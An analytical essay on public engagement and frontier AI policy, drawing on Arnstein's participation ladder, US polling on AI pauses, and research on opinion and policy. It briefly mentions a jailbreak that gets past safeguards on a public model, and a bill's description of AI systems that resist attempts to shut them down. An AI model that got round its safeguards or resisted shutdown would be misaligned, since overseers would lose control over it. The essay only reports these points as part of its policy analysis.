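# How public engagement and stakeholder inclusion shape frontier AI policy

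## What counts as public engagement and as a blunt restriction?

Public engagement in AI policy means the ways people outside government and the AI industry influence the rules for AI systems. They may answer a survey, comment on a draft law, sit on a citizens' panel or vote in a referendum. Governments used these methods for housing, energy and medical research long before they tried them for AI. In 2026 protests against AI grew, and American legislators proposed halting the development of advanced AI and the construction of new data centres (the buildings that house the computers AI runs on). Some writers responded that involving the public would lead to less drastic policies. Because "engagement" can mean anything from filling in a questionnaire to holding a veto, that argument is hard to test without definitions.

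Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Under European Union law, according to the European Commission, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission supervises these models under the AI Act, the Union's main AI law, which requires developers of the riskiest ones to evaluate them, report serious incidents and keep them secure. No single body has that job in the United States. Congress can pass statutes, the Commerce Department controls exports, and the states write their own laws. The president can issue executive orders, and Donald Trump used one in June 2026 to set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Democrats won majorities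 in both chambers of Congress that November, though Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought the states might still move faster.

### Being heard and having power

The standard way to sort forms of engagement comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein advised the federal government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a programme for run-down urban neighbourhoods, and saw a lot of participation that changed nothing. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power each gives citizens over the result.

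On the two bottom rungs of Arnstein's ladder, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings and committees to win people over or to "cure" them of their complaints. Arnstein called this non-participation. The next three rungs are tokenism. Officials tell people what they plan (informing), ask for their opinion (consultation), or let them advise, sometimes from a seat on a board, while keeping the right to decide (placation). Citizens have power only on the top three rungs. In a partnership, both sides negotiate and neither can change the ground rules alone. Under delegated power, citizens hold most of the votes. Under citizen control, they run the programme.

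The break between placation and partnership matters most here. Below it, people can speak and officials may listen, but nothing obliges officials to act on what they hear. Arnstein gives the example of a survey in which poor mothers repeatedly told interviewers that they wanted small playgrounds. Most of them did not know what else was on offer, and Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. The researchers recorded the mothers' answers, but the mothers had no part in deciding the choices.

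In Philadelphia, residents won the power to negotiate with the city. City officials brought a finished application of more than 400 pages to a hastily called meeting and asked community leaders to endorse it. The leaders threatened a protest, got a couple of weeks to read the document, and rewrote the section on participation, which the city then adopted word for word. The residents' council got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee. This minority alone would not have given it much power, but it also got more than $20,000 a month to pay organisers and planners, and no plan could go to the city council until the two sides had negotiated their differences.

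Arnstein herself put surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings on the consultation rung. The other placements below apply her test to forms of engagement that she discussed only in passing or not at all.

| Form of engagement | What participants can do | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Answer questions that someone else wrote | Consultation |
| Written comment | Raise their own points about a proposal | Consultation |
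| Public hearing | Put their case to officials in person | Consultation |
| Mini-public | Hear evidence, deliberate and recommend | Placation, unless the organiser promises to act on the result |
| Seats in drafting | Propose and amend the text | Placation without a veto, partnership with one |
| Consent over a site | Refuse a project in one place or bargain over its terms | Partnership or higher, for that site only |
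| Referendum | Decide a question by majority vote | Power over the answer, often none over the wording |

A mini-public is a group that organisers pick by lot to resemble the population, such as the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI in Washington State. Members of a mini-public usually learn far more than survey respondents do, but they may have no more formal power. Residents whose consent is sought for a site can hold real power, but only over a narrow decision. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, in *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), recommends community benefit agreements, in which a company makes enforceable promises to a locality about, for instance, jobs or environmental protection. Such an agreement can bind the owner of a data centre, but it gives the neighbours no say over which model the owner trains there.

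Most public engagement on AI so far ranks low on the ladder. *The Right to AI* (2025) places ordinary practice at informing or consultation at best, and *Lost in Translation* (2025) reaches much the same result with a different scale, which runs from informing the public to empowering it. The United States, Australia and Colombia published background material on their AI policies and invited comments, but did little else to involve people.

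Arnstein conceded that her ladder might need 150 rungs to describe real programmes, and that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. The ladder also measures how much power people have, but not whether they use it well. Her cases all involved a neighbourhood whose residents could elect a council to negotiate for them. Frontier AI has no such boundary. Nearly everyone could claim to be a stakeholder, meaning a person or group that a policy affects, so it is unclear who would fill the five seats.

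### Invitations, protests and votes

All the forms in the table except the referendum are, in practice, mostly invited participation, in which an institution chooses the question, the date and often the people. Protesters need no invitation and choose their own subject. The Tony Blair Institute (2026), in *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership*, reports that hundreds of people joined a march against AI in London in February 2026, compared with the few dozen the same organisers had gathered a year before.

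Voters can remove the people in charge, which no panel can do, but elected officials learn very little from a ballot about what voters want them to do. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. As Lau and colleagues point out, it remained unclear what the new representatives would do about these issues.

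"Backlash" here means organised or electoral opposition to a technology. Unease reported in a survey counts only once people act on it by marching, suing, lobbying or voting. The line between backlash and invited participation is blurry, though. About fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities came to share significant power with residents, and Arnstein found that in all but one of them, angry demands from citizens had forced the city to negotiate. Anyone who counts the Philadelphia council as a success for inclusion would also have to credit protest for it.

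"Early inclusion" means giving non-industry stakeholders a part in decisions while the main options are still open. "Non-industry" excludes developers, their investors and their trade bodies. A consultation can appear early even when officials have already made the main decisions. At a meeting of several hundred people in New Haven, Connecticut, residents asked why nobody had involved them in drawing up the city's Model Cities proposal. The director replied that it was only a request for planning money, and that they would be deeply involved once the money came. But officials had already decided what the proposal would contain, and they asked the audience to approve its parts, such as a health clinic, by a show of hands.

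### From disclosure to a permanent ban

A blunt restriction is a rule that stops a whole activity without distinguishing safer cases from riskier ones. Such a rule might still be right if every instance of the activity were dangerous, or if nobody could tell which instances were. Governments have adopted or proposed the following measures for frontier AI, ordered roughly from least to most blunt.

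1. **Disclosure.** Developers must report facts about their models, such as serious incidents. Nothing has to stop.
2. **Audit.** Outsiders check what developers do. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, a Commerce Department official would license independent organisations for this work, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
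3. **Licensing.** A developer needs official approval before releasing a model, or before training it. Regulators judge each model separately.
4. **Conditional emergency order.** Officials may slow or stop a particular system after a stated trigger. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, one trigger would be unintended AI conduct that causes at least ten deaths, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains.
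5. **Moratorium.** The activity halts for a set time, or until someone meets a stated condition.
6. **Permanent ban.** The activity halts with no end date.

The order is rough, and two of the steps could arguably be swapped. Licensing blocks every model until a regulator approves it, whereas an emergency order applies only after something goes wrong with a model. If the regulator never approved any, licensing would amount to a moratorium. European law has its own version of the emergency order. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, where necessary and appropriate, request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

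A forced shutdown, meaning a government order to stop running or developing a system, has no fixed place on this scale because it can cover one system or all of them. The United States came close to the narrow kind on 12 June 2026, when the government ordered Anthropic, a leading American developer, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the country and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic's other models kept running. The order had the effect of a shutdown, but CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it did not itself require a general one.

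The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that separate Fable, the public version, from the more dangerous Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June, after eighteen days.

If the government had answered the same jailbreak by ordering every American developer to stop work on advanced models until it had written safety rules, that would have been the broad kind of restriction. Legislators have proposed something close to it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, and how blunt that ban is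 depends on how superintelligence is defined. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the target as systems that exceed human cognitive ability. The sponsors' summary also includes systems that match it across a broad range of tasks, which would put the ban's threshold much closer to models already on sale.

The June order also makes it harder to measure backlash by counting shutdowns, because neither protesters nor voters had asked for it. It came from a security finding that, according to Gold, Amazon had passed to the government.

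### The two claims and their rival

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants governments to embrace AI, makes the backlash claim. It argues that under public pressure, governments reach for visible, reactive measures, and policy "tends towards blunt restrictions". Its examples are limits on connecting data centres to the grid around Dublin, American proposals for a data-centre moratorium, and the stagnation of nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. These examples are reasonable, but none of them is a restriction on a frontier model, and what is true of buildings and reactors may not be true of software. The institute also assumes that the restrictions were mistakes, though the claim could be true even if they weren't.

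The inclusion claim is that involving non-industry stakeholders early makes moratoria, bans and forced shutdowns less likely. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, comes closest to this claim, calling public input an "off-ramp" from the worsening argument over AI. Margetts and Mökander (2025), in *New report calls for decisive government action*, describe an earlier Tony Blair Institute paper with a related warning that distrust will undermine a government's growth plans if it fails to include the public in AI development. Neither publication explicitly links inclusion to fewer moratoria. The claim tested here is therefore more specific than what its supporters have written, and some of them might not agree with it.

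Rose's main evidence is from Taiwan, where citizens' trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, credits new digital tools together with changes in values and communication. The rise is striking, but this before-and-after comparison comes from someone who helped run the reforms, and much else happened over those six years. It also measures only trust, so it doesn't show whether a more trusting public asks for fewer bans, which is the question that matters here.

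The rival claim is that inclusion can strengthen opposition, and its two versions lead to different predictions. In the first, opposition grows because the inclusion is token. The New Haven residents had sat through years of what Arnstein called window-dressing, and after the show of hands they demanded control of the whole programme. They later got most of it: a neighbourhood corporation with eleven of the twenty-one seats on the board, and $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant. The Institute for Human Rights and Business hears a similar complaint from people living near data centres, who say that companies consult them and then carry on as before. If this version is right, moving people up Arnstein's ladder of participation should reduce opposition.

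In the other version, real power helps opponents by giving them information, money, a platform and perhaps a veto, so moving people up the ladder would make a halt easier to win. Arnstein's cities don't quite settle which version is right. Residents there used their power to reshape the programme rather than stop it, but they wanted the federal money and so had good reason to bargain. Someone who thinks nobody should build the next frontier model has much less to bargain for.

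## What does the public want from AI policy?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules, and very few want it to stop. Their views on a moratorium are less clear. In early September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found that 68% of likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI. In a poll taken about a week later, Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Both findings may well be right, because the pollsters asked about different things.

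### Slow down, pause or stop

CBS News and the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults. Most feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more feared that people would use the models to harm others. More respondents wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. But most also said that the United States needs AI to stay competitive and must develop it faster than China. Survey respondents don't have to reconcile these goals, but a government would probably find it hard to slow AI development and stay ahead of China unless China slowed down too.

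Data for Progress polled voters on the Sanders and Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 25% of voters opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans, a small gap for a bill from two progressives.

Other pollsters asked about the speed of AI development. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called slowing down a good thing. In Politico's poll, which came closer to asking about a moratorium, 48% favoured pausing work on more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing.

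The answers about speed don't show which policy people want. Respondents who say that AI is moving too fast want something to change, but they could favor anything from disclosure rules to a permanent ban. Licensing would slow developers down, and so would a six-month moratorium or a shortage of electricity.

People also have different reasons for wanting a slowdown. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, published in October 2026. In that poll, 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. A ban on superintelligence mainly addresses the last of these. If two thirds of voters support such a ban, many of them are presumably worried about something else and might be dissatisfied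 with a pause that ended with good rules on runaway AI.

### How the question changes the answer

Fox News ran two polls about six weeks apart, using the same two polling firms, one Democratic and one Republican. In December 2025, eight in ten voters chose careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Fox News, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In January, voters could also say that the pace was right. Three in ten did, and six in ten said AI was moving too quickly (Fox News, *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?*, 2026).

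Respondents content with the current pace could have picked "careful" in December, so the eight in ten include an unknown number who wanted no slowdown. The answer options may not fully explain the difference between the December and January results, because the January question was about the use of AI and the December question was about its development.

| Poll | When | Who answered | Choice offered | Result |
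|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful or rapid development | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Fox News | 23–26 January 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | Use of AI moving too quickly, at the right pace or too slowly | 6 in 10 too quickly, 3 in 10 right, 6% too slowly |
| Data for Progress | Published early September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a bill with a pause and a superintelligence ban | 68% support, 25% oppose |
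| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Answers included slowing down and stopping completely | Slow down, with very few for stopping |
| AP-NORC | Autumn 2026 | Adults | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Published October 2026 | Adults | AI good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |

Offering a middle answer also matters when polls ask about general attitudes. Almost nobody gave a middle answer to the ABC question, and 57% called AI bad for society. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked what impact AI would have on the United States over ten years, and let people answer that good and bad would balance. In June and July 2026, 39% expected a negative impact, 18% a positive one and 35% an equal mix. The questions differ in other ways, but some of the 57% would probably have chosen a middle answer if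 offered one.

Support for regulation also drops when the question presents regulation as a risk. In March 2026, 74% of adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. That same month, Napolitan News Service (2026), which publishes polls of American voters, asked people whether too little regulation or imposing regulation was the bigger risk. The most common answer was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, but only 43% chose it.

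The description of a bill can matter as much as the list of answers. Common Dreams describes the systems that the Sanders and Casar bill would ban as able to surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. Few people would want to defend such systems, but a voter who heard the sponsors' broader definition, which includes systems that only match people, might be less sure. The bill also combines a pause with a permanent ban, so anyone who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both.

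This largely reconciles the Data for Progress and CBS results. "AI" as a whole includes medical tools and chatbots that respondents may already use. The bill would pause only advanced development, and only until there were rules. A person could support that pause and still tell CBS that AI should not stop.

Agreement bias probably also raises measured support. People tend to say yes to whatever a question proposes, especially if they have no firm view, and this affects a question about supporting a single bill more than a choice between pausing and continuing. It may be one reason why support for a pause was 20 points lower in Politico's poll than in Data for Progress's. Another is that more people took neither side in Politico's poll, about 21% compared with 7%. If that 21% had split evenly, support for a pause would have been 58 or 59%.

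The share of people who are unsure about AI policy depends heavily on the question. In Annenberg's survey of February and March, 1% could not say whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, but 33% could not say whether federal or state governments should take the lead. Among all respondents, 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states. Fox's December poll split the federal government into Congress and the president and added the tech industry as an option. The industry came first with 28%, ahead of the states with 26% and Congress with 24%. The two polls could therefore be used to argue for either a national law or industry self-regulation.

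Sponsors choose the questions and decide what to publish, so polls from campaigners and think tanks call for some care. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported on a YouGov poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in September 2023, in which 63% of voters said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. The pollsters also presented five versions of the argument that America must reach superintelligence before China, and most respondents rejected each one. In 2026, however, most people told CBS that the country must develop AI faster than China. Opinion may have changed in three years, but the two sets of questions also led respondents toward different answers. Sponsorship can't explain all of the support for caution on AI, though, since the largest majority for it in the table came from Fox's poll, which was run by a bipartisan pair of firms.

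None of these comparisons isolates the effect of wording, because the date, the sample and often the subject also changed. A pollster could test that effect better by randomly splitting one sample, asking half whether they support a pause on advanced AI and asking the other half to choose between a pause, licensing and carrying on as before.

### A choice experiment in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) avoided some of these problems by using a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between invented packages of rules whose features varied at random. The two political scientists surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

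Each proposal specified a purpose (strengthening either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI), who would develop the rules (government authorities or technology firms), and the level at which the rules would apply (national or international). Every respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. They read a short text on the benefits and risks before each set of three, then picked the proposal they preferred in each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

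Because the features varied at random, safety proposals were on average like innovation proposals in every other respect. Any difference in how often people chose them must come from the purpose. Let $Y$ be 1 if a respondent chose a proposal and 0 otherwise. The effect is then

$$E[Y \mid \text{safety}] - E[Y \mid \text{innovation}],$$

and it came to 12 percentage points, or about 56% against 44%. People also preferred government to firms and international to national rules, but those effects were only about a quarter as large.

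The 12 points slightly understate the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, the figures imply that safety beat innovation roughly 60% of the time, a clear but not overwhelming preference. Respondents also chose the first proposal 56% of the time. This does not bias the result, because safety came first about as often as innovation did, but it suggests that a fair number of people chose without much thought. About four in ten failed a demanding attention check, and the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

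The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to be statistically significant in China. Brazilians leaned slightly towards letting firms write the rules, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between firms and governments. Respondents generally preferred international to national rules, but not in the United States or China, the two countries whose agreement a global slowdown would need most. Americans showed no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

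Left-right ideology made little difference to these preferences, but people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable cared more about safety. Social position also mattered. The preference for safety was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of the three. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison, so it needs replication. If it holds up, it is a problem for consultations, which probably attract more of the first group than the second.

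We can't tell from the experiment how many people want a halt, because no option was a ban. Someone who wanted frontier AI stopped forever and someone who only wanted companies to report accidents would both have picked safety. No option left AI unregulated either. The proposals covered uses of AI in three fields, whereas a moratorium would stop companies from building the models. Respondents separately rated their agreement that AI requires regulation, and the average was 5.28 out of 7. That question is prone to agreement bias, and few people would have reason to object to regulation in such general terms.

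Lundgren and Tallberg infer that governments that put innovation first may face more public resistance. They may be right, but the experiment measured what people choose when asked about AI policy in a survey, and resisting a policy takes more than preferring a different one.

### How stable the views are

Americans' overall concern about AI has barely changed in three years. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, and the figure has been between 50% and 52% in every survey since the summer of 2023. It was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, so the jump came in the months after ChatGPT launched.

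*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman et al., 2025) surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and a fresh sample of about the same size in mid-2023, asking about several kinds of decision that AI might make or help with. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys may explain the change, but comparing two dates can't rule out other causes.

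Answers to other questions have been less stable. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked registered voters whether programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. In July 2025, 48% said good and 28% said bad, but by December the split was 41% to 40%. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, with the sharpest change among young adults. Claims about age groups need particular care because the pattern varies with the poll and the question. In Fox's December poll, voters under 30 favoured careful development more than those over 65 did, but in January older voters were more likely to say that AI was moving too fast.

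Average opinion can stay steady while individuals change their minds in opposite directions. To check for this, Annenberg surveyed the same 1,241 adults twice in 2026, about four months apart. The correlation between people's first and second answers on AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean the first answer perfectly predicted the second. For how often they had used AI in the past month, it was 0.66. People's opinions were therefore about as consistent as their reports of their own behaviour, which suggests they held real opinions rather than guessing, though many changed their answers.

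The share of respondents who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change within the margin of error. The share who opposed a data centre in their own area rose from 49% to 61% over the same months.

### Concern and salience

If concern has been flat since 2023, it can't easily explain why organised opposition grew in 2026. Salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, may explain it better. A person can think for years that AI is moving too fast without voting, marching or writing a letter about it.

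Pollsters usually measure whether people think of an issue without prompting by asking them to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. A poll about AI cannot measure this because its questions already mention AI. Neither can the NBC exit poll on AI and data centres, if its question named them.

A weaker test is to ask about AI next to other issues. In December 2025, CBS News (2025) asked adults whether the Trump administration was focusing too much, too little or about the right amount on several subjects. Most (73%) said it focused too little on lowering prices. On promoting AI, 45% said too much and 43% said about right. More people said it focused too much on tariffs (59%) and deportations (49%). The AI figure is ambiguous because some of the 45% may have feared AI, while others may just have wanted the administration to spend more time on prices.

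The public also knows little about AI. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) let people describe their worries about AI in their own words, and the most common were a lack of regulation, lost jobs and misinformation. Most respondents had little to say about six AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. These voters could support a licensing law or a moratorium without knowing much about which companies it would affect.

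Even voters who care a lot about AI may struggle to act on that concern. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party to handle AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to do so.

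## How does public opinion become policy?

*The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that alarm about a new technology usually leads to regulation. In this account, problems pile up, the public calls for action, and politicians bring in new rules because those who dismiss the problems lose credibility. It cites cars, television and the internet as examples, but doesn't count the times when the public was alarmed and governments did nothing. Political scientists have tried to count both outcomes, and their results give reason to doubt that the majorities in AI polls will become law.

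### Opinion and policy often move together

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared changes in American public opinion with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979. The two tended to move in the same direction, especially when the opinion change was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro found evidence that opinion was often a direct cause of policy, and affected policy more than policy affected opinion. They also warned against concluding that American politics is responsive in all cases.

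Americans became much more concerned about AI after ChatGPT's launch, and they have remained so. It is harder to establish how salient the issue is to them. Based on Page and Shapiro's evidence, policy should start to change when people begin to weigh AI against other issues, which may be years after they begin to worry about it.

Gilens and Page estimate in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) that, in studies of this kind, policy changes in the same direction as public opinion about two thirds of the time. Chance alone would produce a match half the time, so the link is real but not overwhelming. They also suspected that much of it was coincidence. If rich people or lobbyists get their way and ordinary voters happen to want the same thing, policy will appear to follow the voters.

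### What happened to 1,779 proposals

To separate these influences, Gilens and a team of assistants collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking a national sample whether it favoured a specific change in federal policy. They estimated support at the 50th income percentile ("average citizens") and at the 90th ("economic elites"), and checked whether the change happened within four years. They also counted the powerful lobbies on each side:

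$$A = \ln\left(F + \tfrac{1}{2}f + 1\right) - \ln\left(O + \tfrac{1}{2}o + 1\right)$$

Here $F$ and $f$ are the numbers of groups strongly and somewhat in favour, and $O$ and $o$ are the numbers strongly and somewhat opposed. Because the formula uses logarithms, adding a second group has more effect than adding an eleventh group.

Gilens and Page then estimated how strongly each of the three predicted policy change, first separately and then together in one model.

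| Whose preferences | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with all three |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

With the other two groups held at neutral, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens wanted it. When support among elites rose from one in five to four in five, the chance went from 18% to 45%. Journalists took this as proof that America was an oligarchy.

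The two income groups mostly agree. Their support for proposals has a correlation of 0.94 in the raw data and 0.78 after a correction for survey error. A regression can distinguish between them only by using the cases where they differ. Gilens and Page also used "elites" with household incomes of only about $146,000 in 2012 dollars as a stand-in for the truly wealthy.

Bashir (2015) simulated a world in which average citizens had more than half as much influence as elites. In over a fifth of the trials, the method still estimated citizens' influence at about zero. But the simulation was seriously flawed because it discarded about 95% of the datasets it generated, and those it kept had unusually weak links between citizens' preferences and policy. When Gilens reran it without that filter, and without another step that shrank the coefficients, it produced near-zero estimates less than 1% of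 the time. Bashir's simpler observations hold up better. When average citizens and elites disagreed, each side got its preferred outcome about equally often, and the full model explained only 7% of the variation in outcomes.

*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) challenges a related, earlier finding by Gilens. Gilens looked only at proposals on which rich and poor differed by more than ten points, and found that policy followed the preferences of the rich but not those of the poor. Enns attributes this result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears when the groups are combined. Invented numbers can illustrate how this happens.

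| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| The rich | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Within each pair of rows, more support from the poor goes with a higher chance of adoption. Across all four rows, the link disappears. The chance of adoption is 35% at 30% support, averages 35% at 50%, and is 35% at 70%. It still rises from 25% to 45% as support from the rich grows. Two explanations fit these rows equally well. Officials may follow only the rich, or they may weigh both groups equally while proposals that the rich like more gain ten percentage points from something else, such as lobbyists or politicians' own views.

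Enns also concludes that the real data cannot show whether policy ignores the median voter. The same method would imply that federal policy ignored women, independents and Democrats for two decades, which is hard to believe. The 2014 regression used a different approach, but its result depends on how much survey error the two income groups share, which nobody knows. When Enns treated the public as one group, the coefficient for the public was 3.11 and the coefficient for business lobbies was 2.37, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

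Few policy outcomes may be at stake in this dispute. Gilens pointed out that affluent people were twice as likely as middle-income people to get policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied that this gap came from 5.1% of the data, and that treating the two groups equally would have changed only about 20 outcomes.

The finding that matters most for AI is how often majorities got the policy changes they wanted, which can be counted without a regression. Narrow majorities got them within four years only about 30% of the time, and majorities of 80% about 43% of the time. By Bashir's count, elites did only slightly better when 80% of them wanted a change. If a pause on advanced AI were a typical proposal, 68% support would give it a chance between about 30% and 43%. It would probably do worse, because lobbies would oppose it. When five powerful groups strongly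 opposed a change and none favoured it, its estimated chance of adoption was 16%.

### The public as a thermostat

A poll and its outcome four years later don't show whether voters notice what the government does in between. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that they do, and that they want less of a policy once they have more of it. Demand for more policy, $R$, equals the level that the public prefers, $P^*$, minus the current level, $P$:

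$$R = P^* - P$$

Demand can therefore fall because people change their minds, which lowers $P^*$, or because the government acts, which raises $P$. Suppose 0 means no rules for frontier AI, 100 means a complete halt, and the median voter wants 60.

| Event | Preferred level $P^*$ | Current level $P$ | Demand for more $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no rules | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| An audit law passes | 60 | 50 | 10 |
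| An accident alarms voters | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| A strict licensing law passes | 75 | 85 | −10 |

The audit law cuts the median voter's demand for stricter rules from 40 to 10, although nobody has become less worried about AI. The licensing law goes further than the median voter wants, so that voter now wants looser rules. For someone who wanted a complete halt from the start, the audit law cuts demand only from 80 to 50, which leaves plenty of reason to protest. Moderate rules could therefore satisfy most voters and still leave the protest movement intact.

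Wlezien tested the model on American spending. He measured $R$ using surveys that ask whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount, subtracting the share who answered "too much" from the share who answered "too little". From 1977 to 1991, a 1% rise in defence appropriations lowered net support for more defence spending by 2.7 points. He used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union to account for changes in $P^*$. The estimate is based on only fifteen yearly observations, but it barely changed when he dropped the two years with the largest increases.

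For social programmes, the effect was only 0.18 points, and it appeared reliably only when he added the programmes together. Apart from welfare, the public didn't respond to changes in particular programmes. Wlezien attributes this to people hearing less about them. In Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka say that news coverage gives the public a good signal of where policy is heading. A law that made developers file incident reports with a federal office might get little coverage, in which case demand for regulation wouldn't change. The public's response to social programmes as a group also suggests that a well-known law on children's chatbots could lower demand for rules on frontier models, even if the law didn't cover those models.

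The mechanism can also work without changing poll results. If models become more dangerous as fast as legislators add rules, $P^*$ rises along with $P$, and a pollster who asks each year whether the government has done enough will keep getting the same answer.

The thermostat model may not fit AI at all. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that it describes partisan issues, while nonpartisan issues and long cultural shifts follow other patterns. The Sanders and Casar bill had similar support in both parties. If opinion on AI stays similar across parties, a new law might reduce public demand for further action less than the table suggests.

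### Who shapes the preferred level?

Politicians, experts and companies all try to change public opinion, so they may have created some of what looks like public pressure on them. They don't usually change it much in a short time. Across 80 policy questions that American pollsters repeated within weeks or months, the first result accounted for 85% of the variation in the second. Commentators and experts on television news seem to have had the most effect on the remaining variation.

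Party leaders and industry executives may have more room to shape public opinion on AI, because most people know little about the companies or the bills. The industry's message has also changed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for regulation when he testified before Congress in 2023 but saw no need for it in May 2025, according to Brookings. Party leaders could have more influence than executives, since voters haven't yet settled on which party to trust with AI. If one party embraced a moratorium and the other opposed it, many voters might adopt their party's position. The issue would then become partisan, and public opinion might begin to follow the thermostatic model, in which support for more regulation falls as regulation increases.

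Gilens and Page acknowledge that elites may shape what the public wants, and that this could help explain why the two agree so often.

### When business wins quietly

Companies don't need to persuade the public on issues it isn't following. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers generally got the rules they preferred, because few voters followed the subject and politicians relied on managers' expertise. Managers had a harder time on executive pay, which angered voters. A lobby's expertise and seats on working groups help it most when voters pay little attention, since a politician can gain by defying the lobby once voters care.

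Gilens and Page credit the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider with the view that business prevails when a conflict is narrow and gets little public attention. Their data can't test this well, because it covers only issues prominent enough for national pollsters to ask about. Even on these issues, business groups had nearly twice the combined influence of mass-membership groups. One business group had about as much influence as one mass-membership group, but roughly twice as many business groups took part.

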